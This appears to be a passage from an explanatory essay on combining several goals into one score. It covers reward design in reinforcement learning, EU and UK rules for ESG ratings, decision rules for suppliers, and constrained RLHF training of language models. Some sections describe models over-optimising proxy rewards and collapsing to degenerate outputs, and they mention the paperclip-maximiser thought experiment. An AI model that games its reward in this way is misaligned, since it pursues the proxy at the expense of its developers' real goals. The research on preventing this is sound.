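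### Is one reward enough?

Machine-learning researchers have debated whether intelligence requires separate goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward is normally a single number. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that maximising such a number could be enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. In their example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals.

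Silver and colleagues, all at the AI company DeepMind, take their best example from the board game Go. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had struggled to combine the solutions. DeepMind's AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all these skills together. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a specialised case, since one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

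Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that a single reward is the special case in which the number of rewards is one. Go may have one clear objective, but most tasks have several, and maximizing a weighted combination can't select compromises like supplier B. Animals don't seem to work with one reward either. An animal must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours or days, and how much it values food depends on how recently it ate.

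Vamplew and colleagues also object on grounds of safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Silver and colleagues offer this as a route to general intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues think it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

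The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is about which abilities emerge, not whether anyone would want the result, so the pebble collector would confirm it. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. Their case is stronger on control, but several rewards don't guarantee control, because a list of goals can also leave out something important.

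Their proposed agent also needs a rule for choosing among trade-offs, and they suggest a utility function, so the agent still chooses by a single criterion. People can inspect this rule and replace it without retraining the agent from scratch, which is a substantial practical advantage. But that advantage doesn't show a limit on what a single number can express.

Vamplew and colleagues claim that a weighted sum cannot represent strict priorities, where any gain in safety outranks any gain on emissions. This is true when scores can vary continuously. But if both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a weight of 101 on safety and 1 on emissions reproduces the strict order.

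### What a single reward can express

Later proofs have made these limits more precise, and several of them concern memory. According to Bowling and colleagues, a reward that can depend on everything that has happened so far can represent any preferences that satisfy the four assumptions. Most algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For a Markov reward to represent the preferences, they must also satisfy a fifth assumption, roughly that adding the same experience before two possible futures either leaves the gap in value between them unchanged or shrinks it by a factor that depends only on that experience.

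*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some very simple tasks fail this test. Suppose a delivery robot should take different routes on Monday and Tuesday, in either order, and each day's reward depends only on that day's route. The good plans are north–south and south–north, and the bad ones are north–north and south–south. Together, the two good plans earn the same reward as the two bad ones, because each pair uses each route once on each day. The good plans therefore can't both earn more than the bad ones. One reward is enough if the robot's description of its situation on Tuesday includes Monday's route.

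Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, ranking by the worst result, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one reward while keeping another at or above a minimum. The bent scale that helped supplier B doesn't work here, because the designer would have to bend each goal's final total, but the reward is given step by step.

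Skalse and Abate's result is about ranking every policy correctly. They require this because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time, there is always a Markov reward that ranks it highest. But to design that reward, the designer must already know which policy is best.

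Other goals resist any single number whose average an agent maximises. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, explain that having many goals isn't the obstacle, since a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst. The obstacle is a goal that acts as a limit. Suppose a company wants the highest profit it can get while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above:

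| Plan | Profit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Risky | 10 | −2 |
| Very safe | 0 | +2 |
| Half careful, half very safe | 2 | +1 |
| Half risky, half very safe | 5 | 0 |

The company prefers the careful plan to the risky one because the risky one breaks the limit. But if it mixes each of them equally with the very safe plan, both mixtures stay within the limit, and it prefers the one containing the risky plan because that one earns more. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show where their theorem stops applying.

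Some companies would stand by both choices, and a separate limit is the right way to state their goal. Others would accept a tiny breach in return for an enormous profit, so a single number with a steep penalty for breaches would describe their goal better than a limit.

Groups can also have intransitive preferences, as the three investors did when their majority votes on climate, discrimination and biodiversity formed a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same problem to learned rewards. If people's pooled preferences favor response A over B, B over C, and C over A, a matching reward would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. No formula can do that, whether it adds, multiplies or takes the lowest score. Separate scores would show the disagreement more clearly, but they wouldn't settle which response to choose.

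### Opposite reasons for breaking up ESG

Some people who want environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores separated dislike ESG as a whole. Mueller (2024) argues in *The Incoherence of ESG*, published by the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, that investors should judge environmental and governance questions independently and drop the social category because it is the most ideological and the least connected to profit. Mueller quotes Terrence Keeley, formerly of the asset manager BlackRock, who warns that averaging excellent social and governance scores with a poor environmental one can hide a devastating risk.

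Mueller's best examples are Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's founders hold most of its votes with less than 12 per cent of the shares, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's with less than 15 per cent. Mueller writes that both companies still score highly on ESG, partly because they produce fewer emissions than companies in other industries. If so, their low emissions are making up for governance that gives other shareholders little say.

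Mueller also points to disagreement between raters. In 2021 MSCI rated Coca-Cola above PepsiCo, while Sustainalytics considered PepsiCo the lower risk. Separating the goals wouldn't resolve this, since in the data that Berg and colleagues studied, raters agreed less about separate social and governance scores than about the overall rating.

Supporters of ESG investing want to split it so that their goals count for more. *Green Dilution* made this case for carbon. *Making ESG Real* (Goldhaber, 2023), from New York University's Stern business school, proposes funds that pursue a specific environmental or social objective and openly put it ahead of returns. Goldhaber writes mainly about low-paid workers, but one example is about emissions. In 2021 MSCI upgraded McDonald's ESG rating after the company made its European packaging less wasteful, as the law required. Methane emissions from McDonald's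 beef supply chain were growing, but MSCI didn't consider them a financial risk to the company.

Splitting the rating into three would not have changed that result. Packaging and methane are both environmental, so a separate environmental score could have risen for the same reason. Methane would count only if a rater measured it and didn't let better packaging offset it.

Mueller and Goldhaber disagree about that step. Mueller complains that many ESG criteria have nothing to do with a company's finances, while Goldhaber objects that raters look at harm to shareholders instead of harm to the world. Separate scores would let investors on either side ignore the parts they don't care about, but someone would still have to decide whether a burger chain's environmental score should include its cattle.

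## Does publishing the components separately help?

Disaggregation means reporting or optimising distinct goals separately instead of through one score. Its mildest form is disclosure, where the rater keeps the total score and publishes the component scores with it. EU law has required a version of this for ESG ratings since 2 July 2026.

### What the EU rules require

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) covers opinions and scores on environmental, social or governance matters if they use an established method and a defined ranking system. Its 52 opening recitals explain its purpose, and the binding articles and annexes follow.

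According to recital 26, raters should provide separate environmental, social and governance ratings instead of a single one. Article 23(2) makes this the default, but Article 23(3) lets a rater provide a single rating if it discloses the weights of the three categories and explains how it chose them. The European Parliament's *Transparency and integrity of Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) rating activities*, an official summary of the law, leaves out this exception and presents separate ratings as mandatory.

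Annex III lists what a rater with a combined rating has to disclose, and to whom:

| Information | To the public | To subscribers and rated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of E, S and G | Yes | Yes |
| Topics within each category | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the rating concerns risks to the company, its impact or both | Yes | Yes |
| Results for E, S and G | Not required | Yes |
| Main indicators in each category and how the rater weights them | Not required | Yes |

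Suppose a rater weights the three categories equally and gives two companies 60 each. One company has 60 in every category, while the other has 20 for E and 80 for both S and G. The public sees the same total and the same weights for both. Only subscribers and the second company have a right to see its E score of 20.

The published weights are also nominal, so they may not match each category's real influence on the total. Only a subscriber with the category results for enough companies could work out that influence.

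Article 28 of the law forbids ESMA (the EU's securities regulator), the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with rating methods, and recital 36 describes the diversity of methods as good for users and for competition. Officials therefore cannot tell a rater to stop letting good governance offset pollution.

### Where the split came from

The European Parliament's economic affairs committee added the split to the Commission's draft because a combined rating can "obscure poor performance" on individual measures, according to ESG Investor's *Split Disclosure on ESG Ratings Offers "Stronger Transparency"*. The OECD had made a similar complaint about composites in general.

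The committee wanted raters to disclose the rating for each factor as well as its weight. Recital 33 of the final law repeats this almost word for word, but the binding text guarantees the factor results behind a combined rating only to subscribers and rated companies. Finance Watch, a campaign group, had wanted raters to publish three scores instead of merging them into one "synthetic rating".

### Which raters the law covers so far

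Existing raters that wanted to stay in the EU market had to notify ESMA by 2 August 2026 and apply for authorisation or recognition by 2 November. Small raters only had to send a notification by 2 November to join a temporary regime, but they still have to meet the transparency rules.

No rater was authorised when the law began to apply in July, according to Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a guide for fund managers. In mid-August, ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers in accordance with the Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026) contained 13 firms, five of them German and four Italian, all under the temporary regime. MSCI, Sustainalytics and ISS were among the large raters that had notified ESMA by then, according to Valori's *Cosa cambia (e cosa no) per i fornitori di rating Esg*.

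According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, raters that missed the November deadline have to stop, while those that applied may continue until ESMA decides on their applications. A rating on sale in December 2026 may therefore come from a firm whose application is still pending.

The Commission must evaluate the law by January 2029. The European Parliament and Council asked it to assess, among other things, whether ratings have become more reliable and whether people use misleading ones less. Their list of questions does not include whether anyone uses the category scores.

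### The British rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, published its final rules for ESG raters on 3 November 2026. Raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027, and the regime starts on 29 June 2028, according to the FCA's *ESG ratings*. Like the EU, the FCA does not require raters to use a particular method.

Under the FCA's final rules, ESG raters will have to publish basic information about each product and give more detail to subscribers, and to rated companies that request it (Legal 500, *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers*, 2026). The FCA's consultation, opened in December 2025, was more specific. It proposed that raters tell the public how they weight or aggregate their factors, and show subscribers the factors, criteria and data behind each individual rating, with weights where they apply.

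Neither the disclosures listed in the consultation nor Legal 500's summary of the final rules includes a duty to provide separate E, S and G ratings. This may not matter much to a subscriber, since seeing the factors and weights behind a grade is more informative than seeing three category scores, provided the factors come with results. The EU's default is more useful to a reader who would never rebuild a score from its factors.

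The two regimes differ more clearly in what they exempt. British law excludes ratings that index providers make solely for their own index methods and ratings that asset managers make only for fund marketing. The EU also exempts some financial firms from authorisation, but a firm that shows its own ESG rating in its marketing must publish the same information that a rater must. Britain has no matching disclosure duty for exempt ratings, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA to consult on regulating ESG ratings providers*.

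These exclusions save firms from needing a second permission, but the one for indices is awkward because an index formula can turn a total directly into share purchases, giving hidden compensation its most immediate effect. The FCA has said it will check whether its existing rules for such firms are strong enough.

Disclosure may not make ratings easier to compare either. Cindrak (2026), in *Regulating the Raters*, points out that the FCA's proposal asked raters to state their assumptions about materiality without defining the term, so two raters could comply while answering different questions. Cindrak's firm, Minerva, has an interest in lighter rules, but the objection fits the long-standing disagreement over financial and impact materiality.

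### Would investors use the parts?

The clearest test would be to give some investors an overall grade and others the same grade with its three parts, then compare what they buy. The supporters quoted by ESG Investor offered predictions instead. Vincent Vandeloise of Finance Watch expected separating the parts to help investors, and Emily Julier, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, thought investors could use the weightings to suit their own strategies.

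Two earlier cases give some reason to doubt that publishing the components separately helps. The World Bank publishes no overall score for each economy in Business Ready, but others average the three scores it does publish and rank countries by the result. When Tesla left the S&P 500 ESG Index, the index provider could explain which marks had lowered its score, but the rule was still based on the total. Both cases suggest that a total can keep its influence even when the parts are visible, though neither involved investors choosing between a grade and its parts.

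Investors who want to use the parts also have to know what each one means. The EU law requires that subscribers receive the three results in a form that makes the categories comparable, but it doesn't regulate the methods needed to make them comparable. MSCI, for instance, calculates governance differently from its other issues, so a 6 for governance and a 6 for carbon emissions don't represent the same level of performance.

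A separate environmental score can also mislead if it measures financial risk relative to industry peers, because a heavy polluter may then score well. Raters in the EU now have to state whether a rating covers risk or impact, and whether it is absolute or relative. An investor who assumed that a high environmental score means low pollution would probably find those two facts more useful than the weights.

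Differences in weights also caused only 6 per cent of the disagreement between raters in Berg and colleagues' data. The disclosures on topics, data sources and estimates address the rest more directly, but subscribers and rated companies get most of the detail.

### When the money still follows the total

Suppose a fund buys whichever of these two invented companies has the higher total:

| Company | E | S | G | Total |
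|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 90 | 85 | 65 |
| Q | 60 | 62 | 64 | 62 |

The fund buys P whether or not the rater publishes the first three columns. Someone who notices the 20 can complain or move their money elsewhere, but the purchase changes only if the fund changes its rule. The European Parliament and Council explicitly chose not to regulate how people use ratings, so Mondaq's guide tells fund managers that the key practical issue is whether their raters have the right status and can still be used.

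Disclosure can still change a company's incentives if enough investors act on the parts. Let s be the share of money that follows the E score alone, while the rest follows a total with equal weights. If a company's reward for each point is proportional to the money that responds to it, its incentives are:

reward for an E point = (1 − s) / 3 + s

reward for a G point = (1 − s) / 3

Now suppose an E point costs k times as much as a G point. Working on E pays better only if its reward is more than k times as large, which means

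s > (k − 1) / (k + 2)

A few careful readers will not be enough if the neglected goal is expensive. When an E point costs twice as much, a quarter of the money has to follow E alone before the company prefers to work on E. When it costs five times as much, as safety did compared with reporting in the earlier supplier example, the share rises to four sevenths, or 57 per cent.

The calculation assumes constant costs. With rising costs, the company would shift some effort towards E as soon as any money followed E, so a smaller group of investors could have a modest effect. The calculation also assumes that these investors care only about E. If another group follows G alone, part of the effect cancels out.

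### What the rated companies learn

Publishing the weights helps companies find the easiest ways to raise their scores. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, the harm came from managers who could predict what would change the score. The EU law makes such predictions easier because it gives rated companies the main indicators in each category and the weighting method.

A journalist or academic without a subscription may have only the three broad weights, while the company under scrutiny also has the indicators. The U.S. News university ranking had a similar imbalance. Subscribers can check more than the public, but they may have little reason to publish what they find.

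The risk from publishing weights alone is smaller than it may seem. MSCI had already published its weighting rules before the law applied, and Berg and colleagues could reproduce most of the variation in six raters' scores by estimating the weights statistically. A large company with a good analyst could have done the same. Publishing the indicators is a greater concern because a company can learn from them which policy to write or which figure to report. Companies already seem to have responded to Sustainalytics' criteria this way.

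Some of the law's other provisions work against gaming. A rater may not sell consulting services, although a separate company in the same group may. This prevents a rater from advising companies on how to improve the ratings it issues, as the World Bank advised governments. Raters must also explain to subscribers when a grade has changed because of a new method rather than a change at the company.

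In both the EU and Britain, companies can also see the data and report mistakes, and a rater must give them at least two working days' notice before first issuing a rating. Cindrak worries that companies will raise objections just to gain leverage over the rater. The EU law limits this by letting companies challenge only facts, not the method or the result.

Honest corrections can also bias scores, because a company has little reason to report an error in its favour. Suppose half of all companies start with scores that are 10 points too high and half with scores that are 10 points too low. If only the second group complains and raters fix those errors, half the scores become correct, but the average score is now 5 points too high. Raters could reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of unchallenged data.

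## How can one decision respect several separate goals?

A company that doesn't want to buy by the total needs another rule. Here is how suppliers A, B and C do under the main alternatives to a weighted sum:

| Rule | A (safety 90, emissions 30) | B (58, 58) | C (30, 90) | Who gets the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 60 | 58 | 60 | A or C |
| At least 50 on each goal | Fails | Passes | Fails | B |
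| Safety first, emissions to break ties | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | A |
| Best worst component | 30 | 58 | 30 | B |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 58 | 52 | B |
| Pareto-optimal options | Shown | Shown | Shown | Whichever the buyer picks |

B wins under three of these rules because it is the only supplier without a very poor score. That doesn't make those rules better, since each fails in a different way.

### Minimum thresholds

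The company can set a minimum score for each goal and reject any supplier that falls below any of them. Clean production then can't make up for a worker safety score below the minimum. Funds that screen out companies with poor ESG scores use the same rule.

Someone has to choose the levels in advance and decide what happens if several suppliers pass or none does. All three suppliers pass if the level for each goal is 25, and all three fail if it is 60. The levels should be in real units, because the meaning of a score can change when a new supplier joins. On the original scale, a safety score of 50 means 7 injuries per million hours. Once the supplier with an injury rate of 22 joins and widens the scale, 50 means 12 injuries, so C, with 9, passes both tests without changing anything.

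Thresholds also encourage suppliers to score just above the minimum. If each safety point takes 5 units, B could save 40 units by letting its score fall from 58 to 50 and still pass. C would need 100 units to climb from 30 to 50, so it may not try. Measurement error limits cuts like B's a little, because a supplier that doesn't want to fail by accident will keep a margin. The company can also give larger orders to suppliers that exceed the minimum, but then it needs weights to decide how much each extra point earns.

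### Ranking the goals

In a strict order, also called a lexicographic order, the company compares suppliers on the most important goal and looks at the next one only to break a tie. A wins if safety comes first, C wins if emissions come first, and B can't win either way.

Exact ties are rare, so the lower goal almost never counts. A supplier with 91 for safety and 0 for emissions would beat A. The usual remedy is to set a tolerance. The company keeps every supplier within that distance of the best safety score, then picks the cleanest of those. A gets the order if the tolerance is below 32 points, B if it is at least 32 but below 60, and C if it is 60 or more. The company has to choose both the ranking of the goals and the tolerance, and here the tolerance matters as much as a weight would.

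A tolerance can also reverse a decision when an option that wasn't chosen disappears. With a tolerance of 35, the cut-off for safety is 90 − 35 = 55, so C drops out and B beats A on emissions. If A then goes out of business, the best remaining safety score is B's 58, and the cut-off falls to 23. C comes back in and wins, so the company switches from B to C even though it wasn't using A.

### The worst component and the geometric mean

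The company can also choose the supplier whose lowest score is highest, instead of setting a minimum. This counters the incentive to improve only the score that is cheapest to raise. For example, suppose a supplier scores 50 on both goals and has 20 units to spend, and a safety point costs 5 units while an emissions point costs 1. If the company used an equal-weight average, the supplier would spend everything on emissions. When the lowest score decides, the supplier gains only by raising both scores together, which costs 6 units per point, so it adds about 3.3 points to each.

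But only the lowest score affects the result. A could let its safety score fall from 90 to 30, and its result would still be 30. Comparing second-lowest scores would help only when the lowest are tied. A supplier with 57 for safety and 95 for emissions would still lose to B by one point, despite a lead of 37 on emissions.

That one point could easily be a measurement error, and the error in the lowest score tends to grow as goals are added. Suppose a supplier's true score is 60 on each of ten goals, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its lowest reading will be about 45 on average, 15 points below its true score. The average of the ten readings would typically be off by only about 3 points. The company also has to make sure in advance that 58 for safety and 58 for emissions are equally good, since the rule compares them directly. On the stretched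 scale, C scores 65 and 90 and beats B.

The geometric mean is less extreme and still lets a high score on one goal compensate for a low score on the other. At A's scores, a small gain on emissions raises the mean 90/30 = 3 times as much as the same gain on safety, while at C's scores it raises the mean one third as much. The geometric mean also sets a hidden minimum for each goal. To match B's 58, a supplier with 100 on one goal needs at least 58²/100, or about 34, on the other. A and C each have a 30, so they could never match B by improving only their stronger goal.

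The company has to decide in advance where each scale starts, because one score near zero makes the whole geometric mean low, as Zimbabwe's income score did in the Human Development Index. The geometric mean therefore suits goals that have a natural zero and scores that stay well away from it.

### Letting a person choose

The company can also have a program cross out every supplier that isn't Pareto-optimal and let a person choose from the rest. Nobody has to set weights beforehand, but the company must decide which goals to list and who chooses.

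The program eliminates none of A, B and C, but three options are easy to compare. With many goals it eliminates almost no options, and a buyer facing ninety Pareto-optimal suppliers will probably fall back on a rule of thumb. Applying thresholds first shortens the list, as does treating differences smaller than the measurement error as ties. The method works best for decisions rare and important enough for someone to spend an afternoon on. An algorithm that places thousands of orders a day needs a rule for choosing among the remaining options.

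### Every limit implies a weight

Constrained optimisation sets a threshold for every goal but one, then chooses the option that does best on the remaining goal among those that pass. If the company maximises safety and requires an emissions score of at least 50, it rejects A and chooses B over C, because B is safer. If it required at least 60, it would have to choose C.

This looks as if it avoids exchange rates, but the mathematics brings them back. Suppose one supplier can reach any pair of scores with S² + E² = 100², where S is safety and E is emissions. The company wants the most safety with E ≥ 60, which gives S = 80. The standard method for such problems, named after the mathematician Lagrange, replaces the limit with a price λ for each point of E:

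maximise S + λ(E − 60)

Moving along the curve, one more point of E costs E/S points of S. At the solution that is 60/80 = 0.75, so the gain and the loss balance when λ = 0.75. The term −60λ is a constant and doesn't affect the choice, so the company is in effect maximising

S + 0.75E

This is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.57 for safety and 0.43 for emissions when scaled to add up to 1. A company that had started with those weights would have ended at the same point. A limit of 80 implies λ = 1.33. A limit of 99 leaves only 14 points of safety and implies λ = 7, which means that at that limit the company is giving up safety at a rate of seven points per emissions point. A company that sets the limit without calculating λ may never learn how much safety it is giving up for those last gains in emissions.

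Limits and weights respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose clean production becomes harder, and the supplier can now reach only S² + 2E² = 100². With the weights fixed, the best choice moves to 88 for safety and 33 for emissions. With the limit fixed, the emissions score stays at 60, safety drops to 53, and λ, the rate at which safety trades against emissions, triples to about 2.3. Both methods still require a value judgement. A limit is better when a particular level matters, such as a legal maximum, and a weight is better when a little more or less makes little difference.

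B is a special case because no fixed weight can give it the highest score. By choosing B over A, the company gives up 32 safety points for 28 emissions points, or 1.14 safety points per emissions point. By choosing B over C, it refuses to give up 28 more safety points for another 32 emissions points, or only 0.88 safety points per emissions point. The limit explains both choices, because it makes emissions points very valuable below 50 and worthless above it.

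### Limits on what a model learns

Constrained training of language models relies on the same algebra. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the reward for a model with several ordinary goals and several goals with limits as

total reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + λ₁H₁ + λ₂H₂ + …

where the Rs are rewards for the ordinary goals and the Hs are rewards for the goals with limits. Developers choose the ws. The training program sets the λs, raising each one while the model misses that limit and lowering it once the model is safely inside. At any given moment the model is still learning from a weighted sum, but some of the weights keep moving.

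Constraints can be used to stop a model from collecting too much of a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate quality score rose at first and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

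The researchers then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each reward to its proxy point. Each λ could become negative, which penalised the model for overshooting. This method gave better quality scores than a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers had tuned the fixed weights over ten runs, as many as they needed to find the proxy points. It also held up better when training ran three times as long. But a version that maximised the weighted sum, with the proxy points as ceilings, did worse than the other constrained versions, probably because its training was unstable.

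The targets have to be about right. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10 per cent too low, quality rose quickly but levelled off early. Setting them 10 per cent too high pushed the model past the useful range. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately. The method therefore needs a way to check the real goal during training. In this experiment, the "real" goal was itself an average of automatic text measures, not human ratings, and the test covered only two rewards and one small model.

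*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a comparison, but had to fix it first. When applied to a single learned reward, λ changed too slowly and stayed high long after the model had reached the target. Replacing the smooth function that kept λ between −1 and 1 with a cut-off at those values made λ respond faster.

### Separate models for help and harm

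The best-known use of limits in training language models is for safety. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a single reward from people's comparisons of responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, with costs above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. They then trained the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

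Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made annotators' judgements more consistent, which is an advantage over a composite even before any training. Annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

After three rounds, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. But each round used new data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model, so the limit explains only part of the improvement. A comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, tests the limit better. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did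 better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those from the moving weight. Dai and colleagues did not try any values between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 5.

The limit has a weakness that anyone who distrusts composites should recognise. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average. Suppose four responses have costs of −1, −1, −1 and +3. Their average is 0, which meets a limit of 0, although one of the four is clearly harmful. Very safe responses have made up for a dangerous one. Keeping the goals apart prevented compensation between help and harm, and left it in place between one response and another. (A stricter limit reduces this but can't rule it out.)

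Several later methods try to strengthen the limit:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high confidence.
- A 2026 method called RAD, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises, puts the constraint on the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This goes most directly at the problem of the four responses.
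- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* itself leaves the trained model alone and applies the balance between reward and cost as the model writes.

Another problem is the training procedure. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises Safe RLHF as complex and unstable because it adjusts the model and λ at the same time. The theory behind such methods also tends to cover the average of all the versions produced during training, while developers keep the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that nobody can average the parameters of a large model in this way. It therefore uses a fixed penalty:

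penalty = λ × max(cost above the limit, 0)

The penalty applies only while the model exceeds the limit. This simplifies training, but someone has to choose λ again, and the quantity being limited is still an average.

### Which goal should get the limit?

A limit can also apply to the wrong goal. In their brevity experiment, Li and colleagues adapted the method of Moskovitz and colleagues to maximise correctness while requiring at least half of the model's responses to be brief. The weight on brevity started at 0.5 and fell to zero within about twenty steps, once enough responses were brief, which left correctness as the only reward. Yet Qwen3-4B ended up writing nine-token guesses, with a pass@4 of 0.222, compared with 0.634 for training on correctness alone. By then the model had probably almost stopped writing long solutions, so the correctness reward had almost none to reinforce.

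This is a fair warning about constrained training, but it doesn't test the most natural constraint, a minimum for correctness while maximising brevity. The training also didn't always fail. On two Llama models, the same training with the brevity reward kept accuracy above 60 per cent, compared with about 77 per cent when training for correctness alone. With the faulty reward for negative answers, accuracy collapsed on both models.

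The worst-component rule can work well for choosing among three finished suppliers, but its results in training were just as uneven. With yes-or-no rewards, it credits only responses that earn both, the approach that failed in the brevity experiment. When the extra reward was for negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B kept a pass@4 of 0.387, while the larger Qwen3-4B fell to 0.051.

### Strict order in machine learning

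Setting a limit requires knowing what level is achievable. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) wanted agents that could be as safe as possible in environments where nobody knows how safe an agent can be. Their agent estimates future reward separately for each goal. At every step, it finds the actions within a small tolerance of the best on the first goal, then the best of those on the second, and so on.

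They prove that the agent learns the correct strict order if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions. In general nobody knows that difference in advance. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on the first goal is at most

tolerance / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is how much the agent values reward one step later. With a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss could reach 10, because small concessions add up over many steps.

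The second family of algorithms optimises the first goal, then optimises the second without letting the first get worse. It does this by combining the goals in a weighted sum with changing weights. This resembles constrained training, except that the agent finds the limit itself instead of getting it from a person.

Following the order of goals strictly had drawbacks in the experiments. In a grid with dangerous squares, the safest agent never earned a reward for reaching its goal. In a simulated road junction, none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions better than a random driver, but they learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this "failing gracefully". For a real car, it would be better to stop and report that the first goal could not be met.

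Thresholded lexicographic ordering lets a lower-priority goal count once the higher-priority one is good enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for such problems were rules of thumb without guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they test on benchmark problems.

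For language models, *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness strictly before helpfulness by maximising λ × harmlessness + helpfulness, with λ large enough that no gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of harmlessness. On one test, Mistral-7B's harmlessness score rose from 7.95 to 9.42 and its helpfulness score from 7.16 to 8.37, and on another both scores rose slightly. Since both goals improved together, these averages can't show how much helpfulness the order would cost where the two conflict. (Gated rewards, which count brevity only when the answer is right, apply a similar priority to each response.)

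### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on how the goals are related. If the company can split the work between people, it may not need one rule for both goals at all. Otherwise, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Unrelated goals | Conflicting goals | Strictly ranked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum thresholds | Good, because plenty of options pass | Risky, because few or none may pass | Useful if the higher goal has a natural minimum |
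| Strict order | Poor, because the lower goal rarely counts | Poor, because the lower goal loses every time | Best, with a small tolerance |
| Worst component | Good if the scales match and the data are precise | Finds a compromise, but one bad reading can decide it | Unsuitable, because it treats the goals alike |
| Geometric mean | Good if no score is near zero | Finds a compromise and allows some compensation | Unsuitable, because goals can still offset each other |
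| A person choosing among Pareto-optimal options | Good with two or three goals | Best for rare, important decisions | Unnecessary, because the ranking already decides |
| Constrained optimisation | Good, because the limit usually costs little | Good if someone checks the implied weight | Good if the required level is known and the limit protects the higher goal |
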